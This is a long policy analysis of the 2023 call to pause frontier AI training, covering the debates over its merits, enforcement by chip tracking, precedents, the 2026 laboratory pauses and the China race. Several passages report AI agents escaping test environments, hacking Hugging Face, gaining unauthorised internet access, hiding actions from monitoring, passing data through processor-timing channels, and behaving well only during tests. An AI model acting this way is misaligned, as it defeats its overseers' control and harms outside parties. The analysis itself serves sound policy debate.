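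Cowen complained that the signatories offered few practical alternatives and no account of the politics. Zvi compared this complaint to refusing to call for a ceasefire until everyone has agreed on the postwar trade treaties. When critics asked how long good regulation would take, he answered that a long wait was a reason to begin sooner. Aaronson asked why the signatories chose six months, and Zvi replied that six weeks was too short to accomplish anything and that nobody would agree to six years.

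Staff at the Future of Life Institute expected their reforms to take longer than six months, but said the letter was already building political will for them. They cited UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which had used the letter to press its member states for faster progress on its AI ethics principles. This is some evidence that an open letter can prompt officials to act, but it isn't evidence for the pause, since UNESCO acted without one.

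### What the pause would have stopped

On 13 April 2023 Altman spoke by video at an MIT event, where Lex Fridman asked him about the letter. Altman said an earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, according to Gizmodo, and in that sense he found the letter "sort of silly". In February, before the letter appeared, Morgan Stanley analysts had concluded from Nvidia's sales figures that the training had begun, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

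Altman repeated the denial on 16 May, this time under oath. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* reports that he told senators OpenAI was not training "what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to do so in the next six months. That covers the whole period of the proposed pause and several weeks beyond it. In June he told an audience in India that OpenAI had a lot of work to do before GPT-5 and was nowhere close.

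Altman had an obvious interest in making the letter look pointless, and his phrase "what will be GPT-5" did not exclude other large training runs. But OpenAI's later actions fit his account. In May 2024, fourteen months after the letter, the company announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, and it released GPT-5 in August 2025. AI labs seldom publish the start dates of training runs, so outsiders cannot rule out a larger run in between.

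The Decoder expected Google to release Gemini, the company's most powerful system to date, later in 2023. Google said at its developers' conference in May that Gemini was still in training, and it announced the finished models in December. Outside estimates put the largest version's training compute above GPT-4's. If every laboratory had obeyed the letter, the pause would probably have interrupted a large training run at Google but not at OpenAI, the company most people had in mind.

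By Altman's account, OpenAI did not train GPT-5 during the six months, which is roughly what the signatories wanted from it. This weakens the claim that the pause would have done great damage, at least as far as OpenAI is concerned. It is also a problem for the pause's defenders, because no shared safety protocols resulted. The benefit Zvi hoped for, however, depended on the labs stopping together and on purpose.

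OpenAI also didn't publicly promise to do what it was going to do anyway, though this would have required very little of it. Altman told the MIT audience that he agreed with parts of the letter's thrust but that it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Business Insider reported. OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between training and release, a point he repeated in the Senate, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He evidently preferred a delay at that stage, where his company decided how long it lasted. He also complained that the signatories had ignored the safety problems of what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. That criticism is fair, and Zvi had the same worry about plug-ins. But if the leading laboratory would not make even a commitment that required so little, the hope that easy cooperation would lead to more difficult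 cooperation starts to look weak.

At the same event, Altman said the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). To the extent he was right, a limit on large training runs would have covered less of the progress that mattered.

### Too little, or too much

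Yudkowsky's article in TIME came out at almost the same time as the letter. Zvi reports that Yudkowsky called the letter a step in the right direction and was glad people were signing it, but would not sign it himself because he thought it understated the danger and asked for far too little. Yudkowsky expects that if anybody builds an AI system much more intelligent than people with anything like current methods, everyone will die. He thought that learning to do it safely could easily take thirty years, sixty times as long as the proposed pause. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a limit on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

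None of this refutes the case for a first step, and Yudkowsky didn't say it did. Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the letter even though he agreed more with the TIME article. The two differed over whether to sign a request much smaller than the one they believed in.

Hanson also thought six months was useless for safety, but by Zvi's account he saw little danger from advanced AI and opposed the letter. According to Zvi, Hanson observed that only an indefinite pause could ensure safety. Yudkowsky would agree and conclude that the pause should be indefinite, whereas Hanson concluded that there should be no pause. Hanson's observation is weaker against someone who wants only to lower the risk, since a measure can be worth taking without ensuring safety. But the signatories had asked for protocols that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt",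 which is close to asking for a guarantee.

That standard of proof was Zvi's biggest worry. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. He thought no technology that changes a whole society could pass such a test in advance, so the demand came close to a ban, though the signatories did not admit it. He compared it to American regulation of medicines and nuclear power, but with an even heavier burden of proof.

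Zvi traced the problem to the letter's mixing of propaganda and lost jobs with extinction. A developer might one day show that a model cannot escape control, but nobody can show that it will do more good than harm to the labour market, and Zvi didn't think anybody should have to. He strongly agreed with the economist Adam Ozimek that the pause would be a terrible way to protect jobs. Including these other concerns also didn't win much support, because critics who cared about present harms, such as Bender and Narayanan, still attacked the letter. Zvi would have preferred wording that required developers to be certain, before building a system, that they could contain it and that it posed no existential risk. This test is narrower but still hard to meet. Elsewhere in the post, he settles for robust checks showing that a system is nowhere near the dangerous thresholds.

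A LessWrong commenter would not sign because no audit then available could prove future systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If the pause went ahead and companies then announced protocols that supposedly met this standard, they could ask any signatory who objected that no such protocols existed why they had signed a letter implying that people could find them in six months. Another reader replied that the letter asked for *at least* six months, so someone who expected no such protocols could read it as support for an indefinite pause. The commenter conceded the point but still didn't sign, mainly out of distrust of governments. The exchange makes Cowen's suspicion that a temporary pause would become permanent look more reasonable than Zvi allowed, because a pause with a minimum length and a test nobody knows how to pass has no obvious end.

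Some people worried about AI risk thought the timing was bad. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who wrote about the subject, feared that calling for a pause too early would be crying wolf and make later alarms less effective. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's Effective Altruism Forum post, MaxRa expected much more political willingness to act once AI's economic effects were plain, and was wary of risking reputation on a proposal that might not be well thought through. Chris Leong had argued shortly before that it is hard to get people to do the same thing twice, so supporters should back the letter they had. Another commenter thought that later there would be more companies to stop, all moving faster. The choice between these views depends largely on how the public reacts to repeated warnings, and nobody in the thread had good evidence about that.

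### Barnett's criticism and the replies

Barnett gave the most detailed criticism from inside the community, in a Twitter thread. His main worry was a sudden jump when the pause ended, but he also argued that a moratorium would hurt the safest available arrangement, in which one company, OpenAI, was ahead. A company with a comfortable lead can slow down when its systems become dangerous, while closely matched companies are tempted to cut corners. A six-month pause would use up part of OpenAI's lead when the danger was small. He complained that the signatories gave no clear rule for ending the pause, and said he could accept a more general call to slow down in which researchers moved from improving algorithms to working on safety.

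Katja Grace, who had run the survey of AI researchers that Alexander cited, wrote a document replying to Barnett's thread largely point by point. She was leaning towards signing the letter. Before it appeared, she had argued that people who expected AI to destroy the world soon should think harder about slowing it down, and that their many reasons for dismissing the idea were weaker than they supposed.

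Zvi also answered Barnett, whose criticism he found "concrete and thoughtful". He was not sure that OpenAI led in the ways that would matter in the long run, and he thought a lead that six months could seriously reduce was not worth much. Barnett expected people to recognise dangerous AI when it was close. If he is right, they can save their delays for that moment, and an early pause is mostly waste. Zvi did not think anyone would know that they were one step away, and if so, people who wait for the right moment may miss it.

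The facts about training runs support Zvi's view of OpenAI's lead, though not for the reason he gave. The pause would have left OpenAI's schedule for GPT-5 largely unchanged and held back Google, which was behind. Smaller competitors could still have trained models up to GPT-4's level, so OpenAI might have had more rivals behind it, but it probably would not have lost six months of its lead to anyone.

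### What happened when supporters debated it

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an organised debate on pausing AI, which Alexander described the next month in *Pause For Thought*. All the participants thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, and several had signed the letter. They roughly agreed that a successful pause would involve governments banning frontier models, tracking high-performance chips, and refusing to export those chips to countries that did not join. They disagreed about almost everything else, and Alexander sorted their positions into five groups.

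| Version | What it asks for | Who argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Laboratories stop now for six months, or some other fixed time | Nobody |
| Surgical pause | Leading laboratories stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead allows | An anonymous researcher at a major laboratory |
| Regulatory pause | Frontier training stops until a regulator is in place | David Manheim, Thomas Larsen |
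| Total stop | Frontier development stops for as long as governments can manage it | Rob Bensinger, with Holly Elmore's case for public campaigning resting on a similar view |
| No pause | Work continues at the current rate | Nora Belrose |

The organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple pause that the signatories had asked for. According to Alexander, the letter was such a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported it, and people had signed to show support for one of the positions it compromised between. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. The pause would give some extra time for alignment research and political preparation, but it was not well designed for either.

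The other versions are meant to use the time better. Supporters of a surgical pause want to stop as late as they safely can, because alignment researchers learn more from studying more advanced models. A single leading laboratory could do this without anyone else's agreement. Alexander says the obvious difficulty is knowing when to stop, which Barnett and Zvi had disagreed about.

Supporters of a regulatory pause want it to end when certain work is finished, not on a set date. Manheim proposed an agency that would approve small models with little scrutiny and examine frontier models for signs of danger, such as an ability to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Alexander argues that regulators at least fail in a predictable direction, by preventing good things along with bad ones. His example is the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under which, he says, there have been no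 major accidents and until 2023 no new plants. Both claims are exaggerated, since the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and dozens of plants opened after the commission began work in 1975, but the general tendency is real enough. A regulator would be little use against an AI system that behaved well during tests in order to pass them, and people who expect such systems lean towards a total stop.

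The debate weakens Zvi's position less than it might seem to. He had said from the start that the six months would achieve little directly, and he had in mind a voluntary agreement among a few companies, while the participants mostly discussed government bans. Nobody was defending such an agreement in September either, but by then the six months had passed without one.

The signatories' different goals undermine the idea of a *first* step. For someone who wants a total stop, six months is a small part of the goal. For someone who wants a regulator, it is useful if officials spend the time setting one up. For someone who wants a surgical pause, stopping in 2023 uses up time that would be more useful later, and Alexander notes that this view, taken to its limit, counts against pausing right away. Practice in coordination is the only benefit that would have served all three.

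Belrose objected, in the discussion of her essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, that calling a pause a stop-gap does not mean the global pause will follow. She wrote that supporters had to say whether the stop-gap would be worse than nothing if it never did. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more alarmed about AI but had a similar worry. In *We're not ready* he judged the world far from prepared even for early versions of dangerous models, but thought that campaigning for a pause might instead produce a partial one, with bans in only some countries, or limits on large training runs but not on better algorithms. Zvi's reply to Cowen about ceasefires doesn't address this problem, since a ceasefire that only one army observes can be worse than none.

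Alexander later complained in *Open Thread 427* that most real-world arguments about pausing never reach objections of this kind, because someone falsely claims that a pause has to be unilateral. The 2023 signatories had asked for all key actors to take part.

The argument for laying groundwork came back in July 2026, when 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter asking for the ability to pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi called it the most important open letter in years and repeated his 2023 argument that if nobody lays the groundwork in advance, it will be too late. The laboratories had accepted the principle without a pause in 2023, but they had built little of what pacing would require. In its statement of support, OpenAI talked about helping to develop the tools that could make pacing possible,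 and referred to a need for pacing "at some point in the future". The signatories of the 2023 letter had quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that also said "at some point", and replied that this point had already arrived.

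## Whether a pause could be enforced and ended

A pause can fail because the laboratories won't agree to it, because governments can't impose it, or because nobody will lift it afterwards. Critics in 2023 often raised all three objections at once. Cowen's Marginal Revolution post moved within a few lines from the incompetence of Congress to the danger of a rule that never ends. But the objections need different answers, and they partly conflict, since a pause that cannot be enforced will not last forever.

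### Would the laboratories keep their word?

Suppose only two laboratories can train a frontier model, and each must either pause or train. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for laboratory A (first number) and laboratory B (second number), where 4 is best.

| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A trains** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If laboratory B pauses, laboratory A gets 4 by training and 3 by pausing. If B trains, A gets 2 by training and 1 by pausing. A therefore does better by training whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both train and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the joint pause. If each laboratory fears its own next model so much that training alone is worth only 2.5 to it, each prefers to pause when the other does, and this becomes the assurance game that Zvi's hope for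 the pause relied on.

Laboratories that deal with each other month after month have another reason to keep a promise: the others will start training again if they catch a cheat. Let δ be the weight a laboratory gives to next month compared with this one, and k the number of months before the others notice. With the payoffs above, pausing is the better choice when

δᵏ ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 2) = 1/2

The others have to catch a cheat within six months if δ, the weight a laboratory gives the future, is 0.9, and within one month if it is 0.7. A laboratory that thinks a short lead could decide the race has a low δ, so the people who expect the most from AI may be the hardest to keep to an agreement.

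This calculation assumes that the pause has no fixed end. In the last weeks of a six-month pause, threatening to resume training deters nobody, because everyone is about to resume anyway. An open-ended pause is easier to maintain, but critics feared that nobody would lift it.

Andrew Ng thought the laboratories would never agree to a pause without government involvement. Zvi found it odd to criticise a call for coordination on the ground that nobody ever coordinates. He also dismissed a claim he had heard at a gathering, that the law forbids companies to agree on a pause or to put anything above their core business. He was right that companies may put other things first, since directors may turn down profits for the sake of safety, but he dismissed the rest of the claim too quickly. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, so even willing laboratories may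 need a government's help to pause together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted AI companies in democratic countries to set common limits on the pace of progress. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he thought this legally difficult and said the American government would have to grant an antitrust exemption.

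### What a government would have to check

The enforcement plans that supporters discussed in September 2023 all relied on chips, because chips are much easier to count than ideas. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run gets perhaps 40% of that in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a run of that length needs

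2 × 10²⁵ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6,400 chips

These chips would cost close to $200 million, at roughly $30,000 each. A regulator could make sellers report who buys them, make the owners of large clusters declare what they train, and send inspectors. Countries outside the agreement would get no chips and face the kind of diplomatic pressure that governments use against nuclear proliferation.

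Finding out what the chips have been used for is harder, since the same cluster can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. In the same month as the letter, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that each chip occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was working on, and that developers keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and check that the snapshots matched a declared run within the limit. Governments would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could stockpile them without the inspectors knowing.

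Random checks work well against large runs. If there are N registered chips, a forbidden run uses n of them, and inspectors check s, the chance of finding at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ˢ

If inspectors check 500 chips at random out of a million registered ones, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 6,400 used in a forbidden run. If better methods let the developer do the same job with 640 chips, the chance drops to 27%. Both figures assume that the developer can't tamper with the snapshots.

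In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that nobody had yet built or stress-tested most of the technology. So no government could have relied on technical checks alone in 2023. A six-month pause at four companies might not have needed them, because a frontier training run involves many people, some of whom would probably have disclosed a violation.

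The laboratories began to let outsiders in during 2026. Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators desks, badges, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's risk teams. The evaluators could publish their findings, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable conclusions. OpenAI made a similar commitment. In December Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) called this an excellent commitment but complained that neither company was giving evaluators full employee access, since both had intellectual property to protect.

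Even evaluators with good access may miss things. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found a flaw that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. In 2023 people worried that companies would hide training runs from inspectors, and inspectors now also have to worry that AI systems have interfered with the records.

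### Where enforcement breaks down

Nora Belrose, who argued against any pause in the September 2023 debate, predicted ten bad effects in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Five of them depend on some countries, most obviously China, refusing to join. The researchers who care least about safety would go to work for laboratories in those countries, perhaps remotely. Governments there would invest more in the hope of leaping ahead, and their relations with the pausing countries would turn hostile. Progress in the countries outside the pause would set a deadline for ending it. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would train models on hardware abroad.

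Hidden laboratories are a serious problem for a long ban, but less so for a six-month pause. Anyone renting thousands of chips for three months has to find a supplier, pay large bills and assemble a team quickly. Over ten years, they would have much more time to do this quietly, and the number of chips needed will fall. Belrose's prediction that safety research would need government approval, and would slow as medical research has, also depends on a lasting bureaucracy.

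Her point about loopholes applies from the first day. She expected laboratories operating legally to get round the definition of a frontier model, for instance by building models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. A limit on training compute would close that loophole but leave others. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mainly concerned reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. A rule written in 2023 that counted only the initial training run would not have covered that stage.

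Belrose also expected enforcement to get harder as hardware became cheaper and smaller. In his essay for the same debate, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett wrote that the price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if an international ban raised the cost of making chips by 1,000%, he argued, continued progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. He added that algorithmic progress is faster, citing a very uncertain estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halves about every nine months.

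If language models improve at the same rate, a developer needs 37% less compute to train an equally capable model after six months, 90% less after two and a half years, and about 99.99% less after ten years. A fixed limit could therefore work for a six-month pause, but a government that wanted to hold capability steady for a decade would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers. Barnett argues, from an estimate of how much computation the human brain does, that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level system with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. This is a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4, so a limit set at GPT-4's level would permit it. Nobody knows how to do this yet, and the figure may be much too low because the brain's ability to learn evolved over a long time.

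Barnett concludes that keeping a ban in place for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, though he is uncertain. He compares AI to tax havens. Governments have repeatedly tried to eliminate tax havens, but any single country can gain by becoming one, and it would gain far more from AI. The comparison is imperfect because frontier models require advanced chips that only a few companies can make, whereas a country can become a tax haven with little more than a law. The comparison will fit better if AI becomes cheap enough to train anywhere.

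Belrose opposed a global ban because she thought it would probably fail and would be dangerous if it worked. In the discussion of her essay, she put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if the effort succeeded, compared with 1–2% for an existential catastrophe from failed alignment. David Manheim, who wanted a regulator, replied that "success" could mean a world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections. Belrose's estimate covered both, but she thought some kind of global government would very likely be necessary.

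Alexander thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship. In *Pause For Thought* he argued that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep to them, and that people who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it affected their laptops and gaming computers. Even when he severely restricted everyone's computing power in a forecasting tool that predicted human-surpassing AI around 2040, he could not push the date beyond 2070. He thought a ban might delay AI by a few decades and then collapse. His argument reasonably answers the fear of tyranny, but not the fear that a ban will collapse suddenly.

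### Getting out again

Cowen quoted an old Washington saying that "there is nothing so permanent as the temporary". Zvi objected that the pause was "not a government program at all", since nobody was proposing to force the laboratories to comply. He accepted that government enforcement would have serious downsides in the long run, and admitted he had no idea how to do it without what he called dystopian nightmares. But he did not count those downsides against the first six months.

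This answers Cowen only in part. A government moratorium was the signatories' stated second choice, and Zvi hoped that cooperation between laboratories would build momentum for good regulation later. Cowen also argued in his Bloomberg column that merely announcing a voluntary pause would bring attention from regulators and Congress, and perhaps investigations. He suggested that politicians might then polarise the issue and extend the delay indefinitely. Zvi's reply came before that column and doesn't address how a voluntary pause might become a government-imposed one.

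Barnett stated this worry most carefully. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions on developing advanced AI that would delay its spread by more than ten years compared with no regulation and have no fixed, predictable expiry date. The restrictions would not have to be permanent to count.

Barnett's estimate covers legal restrictions of any origin, not just a six-month pause that becomes permanent. An impossibly strict licensing system would count, even if it built up slowly in a country that never had a temporary pause. Because the restrictions must be legal, a voluntary agreement would not count, however long it lasted. Barnett gave no date by which the restrictions had to appear, so their absence in 2026 doesn't show that he was wrong.

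Barnett thought governments might ban advanced AI openly, extend a temporary ban, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build anything. He thought a temporary ban would naturally be extended, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. Regulators might demand proof that a system was not hiding its intentions, and he doubted that developers could supply it within decades, let alone six months. People who wanted to protect jobs might then take over the campaign to keep the ban, and anyone who expected a sudden jump in capability when it ended would have another reason to wait.

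Belrose expected the decision to end a pause to become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research, and expected the pausing countries to quarrel over when to stop. Alexander, despite his doubts about dictatorship, noted that California had more or less banned building houses without a police state. Manheim was mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but did not believe that a policy everyone agreed was irrelevant would stay in place indefinitely.

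The obvious way to let a pause end is to write an expiry date or a test for resuming into the rule. An expiry date makes the pause easier to end, but weakens the threat that makes laboratories comply. A test works only if someone can pass it, and no one could have met the signatories' standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

### The precedents

Both sides looked for earlier bans, and often cited one that answered a different question from the one under dispute.

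The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best example of a voluntary pause that ended. Leading biologists called for it that July, and about seven months later the Asilomar conference agreed on rules for resuming most of the experiments. But the biologists had much less money at stake than AI companies do. They also knew what resuming safely would mean, because they could sort experiments by hazard and match each class to a level of physical containment, and there is no equivalent scale for frontier AI.

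Manheim and Gerald Monroe, another participant in the debate, drew opposite lessons from nuclear weapons. Monroe thought they showed that a pause was impossible, because many countries had built them. Manheim pointed to the successful arms treaties and to how few countries have the weapons compared with how many might. Limits on nuclear tests are a closer parallel to a limit on AI training. Barnett lists the 1958 test moratorium as a temporary measure that became permanent with the treaty of 1963, but the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961 and the United States had followed. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from far away, but left out underground tests, which were harder to verify. The treaty on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme in breach of it. AEI, an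 American think tank, uses that example to argue against a pause. The two cases suggest that great powers can accept limits on important weapons, but that much depends on whether they can catch each other cheating.

Manheim's other examples were human cloning and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. CFCs were profitable and had many uses, so their ban shows that governments can suppress a valuable product. But manufacturers had substitutes, even if these cost more, and no country expected CFCs to help it dominate the world. Human cloning was never worth much money. Barnett also cites cloning, as an example of a ban with no end in sight. Both uses of the example are fair, which is a problem for anyone who wants a firm but temporary ban.

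Nuclear power is the critics' best precedent on ending a ban. Germany announced a three-month moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last reactors in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter. However, Germany had planned to give up nuclear power before the moratorium. It passed a phase-out law in 2002, and in 2011 it suspended a recent decision to let the plants run longer. In the United States building a plant stayed legal, but by Barnett's account capacity has been nearly flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements. High construction costs and cheap gas also contributed. Temporary government rules do sometimes end, though. In 2014 the American government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and it lifted the pause more than three years later, in 2017.

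### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs before it moves on to more capable models. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of the payoff table, Anthropic is refusing to be the laboratory that pauses alone and gets 1.

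OpenAI then stopped some of its own work twice. The first time was after the July incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned runs were still on hold when it announced this on 18 August. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures there.

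The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. They found several, including a way to pass information between isolated systems through tiny differences in processor timing (The Hans India, *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*). OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. It now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access.

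In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved its security and the model's alignment. He wrote that no incident had caused it. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January.

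*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how outsiders would know that this pause had happened, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. There is some indirect evidence in an October filing, where Anthropic had already told prospective shareholders that it had delayed a new model by more than a month. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Investors do not seem to have punished the company for pausing, at least in the short run. It kept releasing products, and its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though a stock index was adding them that same day.

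These episodes disprove the claim that no leading laboratory will ever stop on its own, and they show that a company can stop quickly and restart without trouble. Cowen's saying about temporary measures did not apply to OpenAI, because the company that lost money by waiting also decided when to resume. The bigger risk with private pauses is that they end too soon.

They are much weaker evidence about a joint pause. OpenAI was repairing a system that had just failed. A company in that position might stop even if it cared nothing for humanity's future, because another break-out would expose it to lawsuits and regulation, so for a couple of weeks OpenAI's payoffs differed from those in the table. A six-month pause while rivals kept training would be about four times as long as Anthropic's minimum delay, and by Amodei's account of how close the companies are, a leader could lose its whole lead.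 OpenAI's rivals kept going when it stopped, as the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests.

Anthropic paused without an accident to prompt it, nine months after dropping its promise to do so. A company that decides for itself when to pause can respond to what it finds and to how far ahead it is, but its rivals cannot plan around a choice it may not repeat. For a joint pause, they need to know in advance what each company will do, and Anthropic gave them less assurance at the end of 2026 than at the beginning. Amodei seems to accept this point. UA.News quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance, and he wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days, except for safety work, and will itself decide what counts as safety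 work, which recreates Belrose's loophole within a single company. According to Zvi, Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

The American government has so far asked for voluntary checks. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A verified pause would need auditors inside every major laboratory, among other things. The commitments announced at the meeting cover model safety and internal controls, but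 they set no limit on training for the auditors to check.

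## Whether a pause would help China

Amodei rejected a general pause in 2026 because authoritarian states might get ahead, which had also been one of Cowen's reasons in 2023. Cowen wrote that Americans were leading in AI and that the technology might extend American hegemony "just a bit more", which he considered critically important. He warned that if America waited, the world might get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He did not expect an international agreement to prevent this, because governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

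The concern about China counts against a pause only if China keeps going while America stops, the lost months matter, and a Chinese lead is worse than the added danger of racing. Most people who disagree with Cowen reject only one or two of these premises.

### What six months were worth in 2023

The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a powerful AI system that might be uncontrollable.

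Their claim about timing was reasonable in 2023. No Chinese laboratory had released a model close to GPT-4 when the letter came out, and the pause would have delayed OpenAI only briefly. But the terms allowed anyone to train models up to GPT-4's level, so Chinese laboratories could have complied and still narrowed the gap.

In *On the FLI Open Letter*, Zvi dismissed a lead that six months could cut into, but he was talking about OpenAI's lead over other companies. His point doesn't apply very well to America's lead over China, because an eight-month lead that shrinks to two months has lost most of its value as a safety margin, and two months might be too short to test a dangerous system properly. Zvi also wrote that China and others would find an agreement much easier to disregard if it tried to control AI at any stage other than training.

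### Would a Chinese lead be worse than a race?

A "more Chinese" alignment problem could mean that Chinese developers would be less careful and more likely to lose control of their AI, or that they would keep control and the AI would serve the Chinese Communist Party. Zvi distinguished these possibilities in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI*. In the first, he wrote, there might be a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it. In the second, the risk might be 50% either way, but people who survive the Chinese version would live under totalitarian rule. He did not endorse these numbers. He accepted that there might be no way out, and that Americans might then have to go ahead "with heavy hearts". But he objected that Cowen used the race to avoid looking at the risk of America building it, which in both examples is 50%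 however bad the alternative is.

Numbers like Zvi's can go into a rough test. Let w be the chance that America gets to powerful AI first if it keeps going, and d the amount by which a pause lowers that chance. Let e be the amount by which the pause lowers the risk that American AI kills everyone, and L the loss if China gets there first, on a scale where extinction counts as 1. The pause is worth it when

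(w − d) × e > d × L

With Zvi's first pair of figures, L, the extra risk of extinction, is 0.25. Suppose w is 90%. If the pause lowers America's chance of being first by 5 percentage points, it has to cut the risk from American AI by about 1.5 points to be worthwhile. If it lowers the chance by 30 points, it has to cut the risk by 12.5 points. So a person can fear a Chinese lead and still favour a short pause, provided the pause hardly changes America's chance of being first. Cowen's essay has no estimate of either effect.

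Aschenbrenner took the danger from China at least as seriously as Cowen did. After the two debated at a conference of Cowen's Emergent Ventures programme, Aschenbrenner published his reply, *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, on For Our Posterity. He expected advanced AI to be, in effect, the most powerful weapon ever made. He concluded that America had to beat China and also needed reliable control over the weapon, which researchers were not on track to provide. He rejected a shutdown and wanted a crash programme of alignment research, along with independent safety monitoring of the laboratories.

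Others think the stakes of the race are lower. Panickssery argues in *China Derangement Syndrome* that China is not going to invade and topple the United States. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that electricity made Edison rich but didn't change the balance of power, and that every developed country now has it. If AI resembles electricity, a delay of a few months can't affect American power much.

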